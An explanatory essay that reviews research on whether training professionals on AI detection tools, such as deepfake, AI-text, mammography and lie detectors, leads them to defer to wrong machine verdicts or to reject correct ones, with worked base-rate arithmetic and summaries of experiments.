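# Whether training professionals on AI detection tools breeds overreliance on machine verdicts

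## What detectors tell people, and the two ways people misuse the answer

An AI detector is software that examines a single item, such as a photograph, an essay, a chest scan, a network alert or another AI system's output, and estimates whether it has some property, for example whether a machine made it or whether it shows a tumour. A person usually then decides what to do. According to The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), banks and insurance companies use detectors to look for fraud, teachers use them on student work, and amateur investigators use them to check viral pictures. Radiologists and security analysts have used comparable systems for much longer.

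A detector's output can have serious consequences. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to its position-paper track through a commercial detector. It rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026).

People who use AI detection tools at work often get some training on them. The worry is that this training teaches them to defer to the tool, so that they pass along its mistakes and eventually cannot judge a case without it. Whether that happens depends partly on how often detectors are wrong and partly on how people respond to the errors.

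### From a score to a verdict

A detector typically computes a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and flags the item if the score passes a threshold. The flag, or its absence, is the verdict. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more synthetic items (those that AI made or altered) but also flags more genuine ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of synthetic items the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items it flags. Both depend on the detector and its threshold. The *base rate*, the share of all incoming items that are synthetic, depends on where the items come from, and no vendor can supply it.

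Users often, without realizing it, lower the threshold for calling a text AI-written. GPTZero, a commercial text detector, labels documents "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", with low, medium or high confidence. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), its "AI" label had a very low false positive rate, but counting "Mixed" and low-confidence labels as positives raised that rate about tenfold. An admissions office that decides to "take the mixed ones seriously too" has lowered the threshold in this way. Running several detectors and acting on any flag also raises the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and 11.9% of the abstracts were flagged by at least one detector.

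Adjusting the threshold does not always help much, either. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, raised the threshold of Pangram, another commercial text detector, from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of recent published abstracts it flagged fell from 15.8% to 14.9%, while the share of AI rewrites it missed rose from 10.5% to 13.8%.

### A worked example

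Suppose a detector checks 10,000 items, of which 200 (2%) are synthetic. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Synthetic | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or 27%. But the detector missed just 20 of the 9,330 items it cleared, about 0.2%. A user who reads "90% sensitivity" as "a flag is 90% likely to be right" overestimates that likelihood by a factor of more than three.

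The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Here that is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. With the same detector, it rises to 82% at a base rate of 20% and to 95% at a base rate of 50%. So a fraud desk that sees only suspicious claims and a teacher whose students rarely cheat could buy the same product, but a flag would be much more likely to be correct at the fraud desk.

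### How reliable detectors are in 2026

The 90% and 5% are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Real detectors have rates well above and well below these figures, depending heavily on what they are analyzing.

Text detectors are most accurate at telling purely human writing from unedited AI writing. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts and 200 unedited AI texts without an error. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before the release of ChatGPT, it flagged only 1. Pangram was less reliable on abstracts that large language models had rewritten. It classified 6.5% as fully human when the model was GPT-5 and 79.8% when the model was Meta's Muse-Glimmer. At those rates, the worked example would have about 2 false flags instead of 490, so nearly every flag would be right, but the detector would miss between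 13 and 160 of the 200 synthetic items, depending on the model.

Writing that mixes human and machine work is much harder to classify. Karr and colleagues had a language model polish 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions, depending on when the original appeared, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers then ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program people use to evade detection, and at least 96% escaped both tools. Whether a flag on polished prose is a mistake depends on the institution's rules, which the score does not reflect.

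Detectors do worse on images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the synthetic images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, catching 52% and wrongly flagging 6%. The best single model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% with under 2% false positives, for a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on synthetic and genuine images) of 79%. At the worked example's 2% base rate, fewer than one in twenty of the average visual detector's flags would be correct, compared with a bit under half of Gemini's.

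Detectors score higher on older tests. One detector in the same comparison averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but only 61% on the circulating images. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that several detectors exceed 90% on an established benchmark, yet most catch under half of the fakes from many newer generators. Detectors are particularly weak at spotting small edits to real photographs. The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans through over a dozen tools and found that most missed AI alterations to real pictures but were fairly good at recognising untouched ones.

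Conventional detectors, at least, are close to useless on video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on generated clips of wars, disasters and other crises. At the same 5% false positive rate as in the worked example, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated clips, depending on the generator. Flagging clips at random would have caught 5%. The researchers also had five people judge the clips, and selected 633 generated ones that all five took for real. The detectors did slightly worse than chance on those. This weakens the hope that human reviewers will catch what the software misses, because a reviewer can only correct a detector on items where the two do not fail together.

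Other detectors look for a watermark, an invisible marker that an AI company embeds in whatever its own systems generate. Since 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required companies that make generative AI tools to offer the public a way of checking for their own output. The publication Indicator, working with the human-rights group WITNESS, examined thirteen companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven. Only one of the remaining tools recognised every test image that its own company's system had generated. Google's watermark checker, SynthID, gave The Intercept (2026) contradictory verdicts on one image. Google updated the tool after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found it labelling five pictures as AI-made or AI-edited when the people who posted them said they were neither. Even when a watermark checker works, it covers only one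 company's products, so an image with no Google watermark may still have come from another company's generator.

Error rates also change over time. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on a vendor's past language models and tested them on the next one. Detection fell from above 99% just before one change of model generation to 3.8% just after it. The version of Pangram they tested went out of service on 30 September 2026. What a trainee learns about a particular detector's weak points may therefore be out of date within months.

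### Accepting wrong verdicts, rejecting right ones

People can misuse a detector's verdict in two ways. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong verdicts that they could have caught, and researchers measure it by the share of wrong verdicts that people accept. *Underreliance* is rejecting correct verdicts, measured by the share of correct verdicts that people overrule. The worked example has 510 wrong verdicts (490 false flags and 20 misses) and 9,490 correct ones. The *catch rate* is the share of the 510 wrong verdicts that a reviewer corrects.

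Several related terms describe causes or consequences of overreliance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. *Complacency* is checking the system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose a detector flags a press photograph as AI-generated. A picture editor who sees that the other photographs in the set are clearly consistent with it, but still believes the flag, shows automation bias. An editor who never opens the other photographs is complacent if the story is important enough to warrant checking them.

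A *commission error* is acting on a wrong verdict, as when the editor pulls a genuine photograph because the detector flagged it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the detector did not flag it. The worked example has 490 chances for a commission error caused by a false flag and only 20 for an omission error. People understandably stop looking for those 20, because even a reviewer who recognized every fake would have to recheck about 467 cleared items to find each one.

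### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy seems the natural way to score a person working with a detector, and it conceals exactly the behaviour in question. Take two reviewers of the 10,000 items. One accepts every verdict and gets 94.9% right, which is simply the detector's own accuracy. The other corrects half of the detector's errors, 255 of them, but also overrules 255 verdicts that were correct. That reviewer gets 94.9% right as well. The catch rates are zero and 50%, and in a hospital or a newsroom the two people would need quite different help. (A detector that cleared everything and never flagged anything would score 98%, better than both.)

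Counting how often people agree with the tool doesn't work either. Two reviewers might each overrule 510 verdicts and so have the same agreement rate, 94.9%. If one overrules exactly the wrong verdicts, that reviewer gets every case right, while a reviewer who overrules only correct ones is 89.8% accurate. Telling them apart requires counting acceptances separately for wrong and correct verdicts, which means somebody has to know the true answers. That is often difficult outside experiments.

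*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, chosen because they tried to separate good reliance from bad. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance.

The phrase "could have caught" raises another problem. If a reviewer would have called a fake image genuine anyway and the detector also clears it, the simple measure counts this as overreliance, though the verdict may have changed nothing. In a stricter approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the 22 experiments, people give their own answer before seeing the advice. Researchers then count how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong, and how often people who were wrong at first switch when the advice is right. This is a better test of influence, but it is an unusual way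 to work. In many offices the verdict arrives with the item, and nobody records what the reviewer would have thought without it.

Asking people how much they trust the tool does not solve the problem, because a person can distrust a system and still rely on it when there is no time for anything else. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review tested novices, mostly lay people or online crowd workers, and about half of the studies acknowledged the limits of using lay participants on tasks that had little to do with their expertise or stakes. An experienced fact-checker may do better than these participants, or may make the same mistakes with more confidence.

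### What is known about automation bias in general

The broadest recent summary is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped produce. The report treats automation bias as a risk to people's ability to form their own judgements. It notes that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, using automation that predates modern AI, found both omission and commission errors. Similar evidence has since built up for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

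In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People corrected the errors less often when doing so took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding is more useful for detection work, because an organisation can change how much work it takes to disagree with a verdict far more easily than it can change its employees' opinions. Still, annotating data online is very different from deciding whether to accuse a student of cheating, where a wrong answer has consequences for someone.

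Bengio and colleagues say people follow a system's bad advice because they overlook signs that something is wrong or believe its judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. Its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so no single estimate of over-trust in AI applies across settings such as hospitals and newsrooms. The possible remedies they list include accurate expectations of how a system performs, greater personal accountability, and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its employees rely too much on AI. They also mention teaching AI literacy, but caution that such measures work in some settings and not in others.

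### Three things that go by the name of training

Training staff on a detector can mean three different things. *Operating instruction* covers how to load an item, what the labels mean and where the result goes in the file, and it may not mention errors. In *teaching about limits*, people learn that the detector makes mistakes. The best teaching of this kind also covers how often and on what material, such as a student's own essay that gets flagged after a language model has only lightly polished it. In *practice with feedback*, people judge a series of items with the verdict in view and then learn the true answers.

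What practice teaches depends on the items used. A trainee who practises on 100 cleared items drawn at random from the worked example has about a 19% chance of seeing even one miss. About four in five trainees would therefore see only correct clearances, and would reasonably learn not to question them. To avoid this, a trainer has to collect real errors or plant artificial ones, a method known as *failure exposure*.

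The claim that training breeds overreliance can be broken into steps. Training raises people's trust in the detector, so they check its verdicts less. They then get less practice at judging unaided and lose the skill, which is called *deskilling*. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. A good session on a tool's limits might lower trust, and reliance researchers warn that trust doesn't necessarily determine what people do. Checking less may also be sensible. If the miss rate is 0.2%, not checking the items a detector has cleared is fine for holiday photos but possibly reckless for cancer scans. And someone who has used a detector since their first day on the job may have no unaided skill to lose, which calls for a different remedy from deskilling.

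Deference also doesn't require the whole chain, since a single wrong verdict on the screen can lead even an expert to the wrong answer.

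## What a wrong verdict does to an expert's judgement

A person can be right to change their mind because of a detector. A verdict is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often the detector gives it for synthetic items than for genuine ones. The detector in the worked example flags 90% of synthetic items and 5% of genuine ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely on a synthetic item. This number is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying it by the person's odds that the item was synthetic before they saw the flag gives the updated odds.

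Suppose a picture editor thinks a photograph is 10% likely to be synthetic, which is odds of 1 to 9. The detector flags 90% of synthetic items and 5% of genuine ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 18, to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. It clears 10% of synthetic items and 95% of genuine ones, so a clearance divides the odds by 9.5.

| Editor's estimate that the photo is synthetic | After a flag | After a clearance |
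|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% |

An editor who raises the estimated chance of a fake from 10% to 67% after a flag, and so calls the picture fake, will be wrong about a third of the time despite reasoning correctly. Deference becomes an error when the editor gives the verdict more weight than its accuracy justifies. An editor who knows the photographer, has seen the rest of the set and puts the chance of a fake at 1% should still think the picture is probably genuine after a flag.

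Many real verdicts are much weaker evidence than this. A flag from the average visual detector in *WildAIGC-Bench* multiplies the odds by only 2.3, which would raise the editor's estimate from 10% to 21%.

The arithmetic also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the editor's. Suppose that, among photographs that strike the editor as only slightly odd, the detector catches 60% of the fakes and flags 20% of the genuine ones. A flag then triples the odds, so an editor who thought a photograph 10% likely to be fake should now think it 25% likely, even though the detector's overall error rates are the same as before. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats the person and the program as a single system whose dependability comes partly from the differences between them. In breast screening, *How to discriminate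 between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that the software's errors correlated positively with those of the people reading the scans. A second opinion that is wrong on the same items adds little information, but it can still make a person much more confident.

### Experience shows when the tool is wrong

Experts often change their judgement much more than the evidence justifies. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but no such system existed and the researchers controlled them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

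| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows that inexperienced and very experienced radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that checked only those cases could not have told which of its radiologists would resist a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to be swayed by wrong suggestions that were more alarming than the truth. In those cases, their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

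I wouldn't read the 60-point drop among beginners as the damage done by a wrong suggestion, however.

 

The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column, so the gap reflects both the loss of that help and the harm done by incorrect suggestions. A grade that is one step off also counts as wrong, even when it would not change the patient's care.

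*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the ten correct suggestions at the start served to establish the system's credibility. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row has some reason to expect the tool to be right about nine times in ten, but it was then right only 70% of the time. The opening set therefore resembles a short training course in which the tool makes no errors. Nobody can tell how much it contributed, because every participant went through it.

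### Silence can do more damage than a false alarm

Testing the same people with and without the tool gives a more direct measure of harm. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later, the readers interpreted the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and scored each out of 100. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

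False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median rate of correct clearances rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that a low score can reassure a reader who was already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

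A simpler explanation is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which was always the one with AI. That would produce both more missed cancers and more correct clearances.

An older experiment avoids the problem of order, but it compares different people. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers examined 60 cases, half of them cancers, with computer-aided detection, software that marks areas worth a closer look. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without it. The researchers had picked the cases so that the software failed on at least half of the cancers. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers with the software recalled 52% of the cancers, and readers without it 68%. The gap was widest where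 the software had placed no mark.

This experiment can't show that readers missed cancers they had caught unaided, though people sometimes cite it for that. No reader read the cases both with and without aid, and the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The NHS experiment is better evidence on that point. Still, the two experiments have different weaknesses, and their results point in the same direction.

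The readers with the software had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly 30% of cancers. In training for that trial, they learned how often marks appear, saw examples of inappropriate ones, and were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the computer's output. They still did worse than colleagues with no software. But what they had learned about the software's misses was wrong for the new cases, and the researchers had deliberately made the change hard to notice.

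Alberdi and colleagues suggest that, on ambiguous cases, readers took the absence of a mark as support for "no cancer". They point out that this is arguably rational for normal cases, because unmarked cases are nearly always normal. The same is true of the cleared items in the worked example. This reasoning becomes a problem when someone lets the high overall rate outweigh a suspicious feature in a particular case.

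False alarms can also mislead readers, at least inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 out of 30 to 7. Moderately experienced readers' ratings fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers' stayed at 19. A veteran can check the marked spot and recognise a normal variant, but when the AI misses an aneurysm, there is no marked spot to check.

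Even the best readers can do worse with the software. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had each judged 180 mammograms with and without it. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis ranked readers by how well they separated cancers from normal cases unaided. For the 44 weaker readers, the software raised the share of the 45 easier cancers they caught by 1.6 percentage points. For the six strongest, it lowered the share of the 15 harder cancers they caught by 14.5 points.

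The estimate comes from only six readers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 26 points, and the analysis was exploratory. But there is reason to expect the pattern, because a reader who would have missed a difficult cancer anyway does no worse when the software misses it too. Years of experience, which protected people in the Dratsch experiment, are also different from measured skill.

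### How a correct judgement gets overturned

A wrong suggestion can do harm even when nobody accepts it outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same 20 with an AI program's estimate in view. They worked against a ten-second countdown on half of the images in each round. The estimates came from a real program that the researchers had trained on only one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

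With the AI's help, the pathologists' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories often need to know whether a sample is above or below 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 aided judgements, the pathologists moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38.

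The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 cases divided by all 560 aided judgements. That total includes judgements where the program was right and others where the pathologist had been wrong from the start, so the share of wrong suggestions that overturned a correct judgement must be higher. A Milan experiment came closer to measuring that share. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in around a third of cases.

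Researchers often measure this kind of influence by the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. For example, a pathologist who first says 20%, sees the program's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 18%, this seemingly moderate compromise has moved the sample to the wrong side of the 25% line.

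Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate is a blend of the pathologist's first estimate and the program's. The first estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the program's 0.44. They note that giving independent, well-meant advice about half the weight is generally rational, and that people usually give it only about 30%, so the average weight given to the program is not a concern in itself. The concern is that the program's estimates still influenced pathologists, though less strongly, when those estimates were poor.

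Time pressure increased the weight the pathologists gave the program from 0.41 to 0.48. They overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best. Relying more on a tool when you have ten seconds can also be sensible, because your own estimate is worse too.

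The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Some pathologists would have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway, because visual estimates are noisy. Noise could also inflate the program's apparent weight, because a fresh estimate and a decent program both tend to be close to the true value, so they will tend to agree even if the pathologist ignores the program. The 7% and the 0.44 therefore probably overstate the program's influence somewhat.

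### Anchoring, shortened search and discounted evidence

At least three processes could explain these results. One is anchoring, where a person starts from the verdict and adjusts too little. Another is shortened search, where the person stops looking sooner or looks in fewer places. The third is discounting contrary evidence, where the person sees the telling detail but explains it away because it contradicts the verdict. Each can lead to the same wrong answer, but telling people to look more carefully would do little for someone who has already looked and decided that the machine is more reliable.

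The pathology experiment mostly concerns anchoring, since the whole image was in view and the answer was a number. How readers search an image is easier to study in mammography, where researchers can track their eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the NHS readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This drop of about 6% accompanied a fall of 32 percentage points in the share of cancers caught. The drop is small enough to make it doubtful that less looking explains most of the misses, although an average over a whole image can hide a complete failure to look at one small lesion.

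*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked radiologists' eye movements across 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast but were better at telling cancers from normal cases. A tool that is usually right directs attention to the right places. The harm occurs in the few cases where the tool is wrong, and average performance can improve despite it.

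Discounted evidence is the hardest of the three to observe because it doesn't show in eye movements, so one approach is to ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a mammogram's grade gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. People don't always report their own reasoning accurately, but the difference is plausible. An overlooked finding sends the resident back to the image, whereas agreement from the AI can raise confidence without a second look. The pathologists also became more confident with AI, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, and those who felt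 more confident in their aided answers had moved further towards the program's estimate.

### Journalists with a deepfake detector

Unlike a radiologist reading a scan, journalists can look beyond the image and phone somebody. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes an experiment that gave 24 US journalists breaking-news scenarios modelled on the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. They had to decide how to verify videos and whether to publish, and they could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

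Most participants began with traditional methods such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector after they met obstacles such as a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied on the detector too much, especially when its result matched their first impression.

That last finding points to a danger that the mammography experiments hardly address. If a journalist suspects that a genuine video is fake and a detector agrees, the journalist does not change their mind, so a researcher who counts only overturned judgements would record no influence. But the verdict may have stopped the journalist from making the checks that would have shown the video was real. If the detector reacts to the same blur or bad lighting that made the journalist suspicious, its agreement adds very little evidence that the video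 is fake.

The team later repeated the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, they again saw automation bias, along with *confirmation bias*, favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Time pressure, the importance of the story and whether anyone had voiced a suspicion all affected how journalists used the tool. Role-play is useful for showing when people turn to a detector and what they do next, but 24 people talking through invented stories can't provide a reliable estimate of how often a wrong verdict reaches print.

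Larger experiments with deepfake detectors have used members of the public. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 400 online participants judge faces with the help of an imaginary detector. They described it as wrongly flagging either 30% or 3% of real images, though half of its verdicts were wrong in both conditions. Participants told that it often mistook real images for synthetic ones became more likely to believe it when it called an image real. The false positive rate alone doesn't justify this, because if the detector misses the same share of fakes in both cases, the one with more false alarms correctly passes fewer real images, which makes its verdict of "real" slightly weaker evidence. The participants' reasoning works only if a detector that raises more false alarms also misses fewer fakes, which is often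 true but can't be established from the false positive rate.

None of these experiments tested security analysts or police officers who check face-recognition matches, so the results may not apply to them. A face search returns the faces in a database that most resemble the one in the picture. Its wrong matches are therefore likely to be lookalikes, which are the hardest errors for a human checker to catch. A security analyst, by contrast, can often check a flagged network alert against other records, much as a journalist can call a source. The damage from a wrong verdict probably depends heavily on whether the person has access to independent evidence and enough time to use it.

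### Do experts do better on their real work?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no reason to care. Five of the studies they reviewed found it among workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, doing tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that were not part of their work. Three studies gave experts a realistic version of their own job and found much weaker evidence of bias, and another four with experts on fitting tasks found none. (The survey's tallies don't quite add up: it counts nine studies that found the bias and then sorts ten.)

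Their explanation is reasonable, because crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and accepting every suggestion is the quickest way to finish. It also fits the earlier finding that people correct AI errors less often when correcting them takes more effort.

But the studies behind this part of the survey don't include the Dratsch experiment or the one by Alberdi and colleagues, which both found large effects when professionals read the kind of image they read for a living. The NHS experiment also found large effects, with a commercial product and readers who had a median of 14 years in the job. Expertise and a familiar task evidently don't eliminate the problem.

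A defender of the survey could reply that these were still tests, in which no patient could be harmed. Two-thirds of the cases in the NHS experiment were cancers, while in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Real stakes might make readers more careful, but the rarity of cancer could just as easily make them more willing to accept an all-clear, since almost every all-clear they see is correct.

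Evidence from actual practice is harder to interpret. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite a population-scale study by Fenton and colleagues in which mammography was less accurate with computer-aided detection than without it. The probability that a randomly chosen cancer case looked more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen normal one was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. This suggests that the harm also occurs outside laboratories. However, the software is now old, and the study cannot isolate automation bias because the comparison was observational and the measure combines missed cancers with false alarms.

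The survey is probably right that studies of crowd workers overstate the problem for tasks where a professional can check the tool's reasoning against records they understand. The claim is less convincing for perceptual work, where the tool leaves nothing on the screen to check when it misses something. A low rate of automation bias also doesn't prove good judgement. Rosbach and colleagues thought their pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether or not the program was right. Experts who behave that way will reject correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

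## When experts overrule verdicts that are right

When a detector is accurate, people can easily lose more by rejecting its correct verdicts than by accepting its wrong ones, which would weaken the case for worrying about deference. In the worked example, a reviewer who caught 30% of the detector's 510 errors would do net harm by overruling more than 1.6% of its 9,490 correct verdicts.

When a person and a detector disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so overruling the detector improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. A picture editor who can phone the photographer may well be right that often. Someone who can examine only the item itself may not be, and training that made this person more sceptical of the detector would then make the results worse.

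### People who made a lie detector worse

The clearest evidence that people should sometimes defer more comes from software that judges whether a written statement is a lie. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the coming week, some true and some invented. They trained a classifier on 80% of the statements, and it judged 69% of the rest correctly. 586 online participants rated the remaining statements on a scale from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. Some worked alone, while others started from the classifier's score and could adjust it either freely or by at most 10 points out of 100.

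| | Overall accuracy | Lies caught | True statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the classifier did almost exactly as well as people who had never seen its score. Most of their mistakes came from believing liars, a tendency psychologists call *truth bias*.

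Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged about three people's ratings for each statement. These averages reversed 54% of the classifier's errors (51 of 95) and 53% of its correct verdicts (114 of 215), so disagreement from the participants was no guide to whether the classifier was wrong. The participants also did not help where the classifier was unsure. On statements that it scored between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time, while people free to overrule it were right 55% of the time.

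The instructions described the classifier only as an AI program trained on some statements, so participants had little reason to trust it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave participants a reason by stating the detector's accuracy. Their 373 online participants read accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, each with a score from a fictitious lie detector. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and they set its verdicts to be correct at about those rates.

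Performance was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. With the better detector, participants scored 0.76, well below the 0.90 the detector scored alone. With the worse one, they scored 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's 0.54.

On a 100-point scale, participants shifted the detector's "lie" scores by an average of 19 points towards truthful, but its "truth" scores by only 5 points towards deceptive. They also made larger shifts when the detector's stated confidence was higher. Some of this second effect comes from the slider itself rather than from distrust of confident machines. A participant who ignored the detector's confidence and always left the slider in the middle would be 5 points away from a hesitant score and 45 points away from a very confident one.

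That can't be the whole explanation, because it would apply equally to both kinds of verdict. When Loconte and colleagues looked only at the size of the deviations, they found that it grew with the verdict's confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of "truthful". However, the researchers had assigned confidence at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one, and participants lost no accuracy by ignoring confidence. With a real detector they usually would, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.76 is better evidence of underreliance than the reaction to confidence.

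All these participants were members of the public, and in the second experiment they earned nothing extra for being right. The lack of professionals may matter less here than in radiology, since Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which police officers were not significantly better than lay people at spotting lies. But an investigator can question the suspect and check the story, which neither experiment allowed.

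### The cost of accusing someone

Rejecting an accusation can be sensible even when it is probably right, because a false accusation harms someone. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 2,040 online participants to judge one statement each. Participants knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Without a detector, participants accused only 19% of the writers.

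The researchers' detector was 67% accurate. When its verdicts appeared automatically, participants accepted 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. Another group could buy the verdict for five pence, and about a third did. These buyers accepted 94% of "true" verdicts and 85% of "lie" verdicts.

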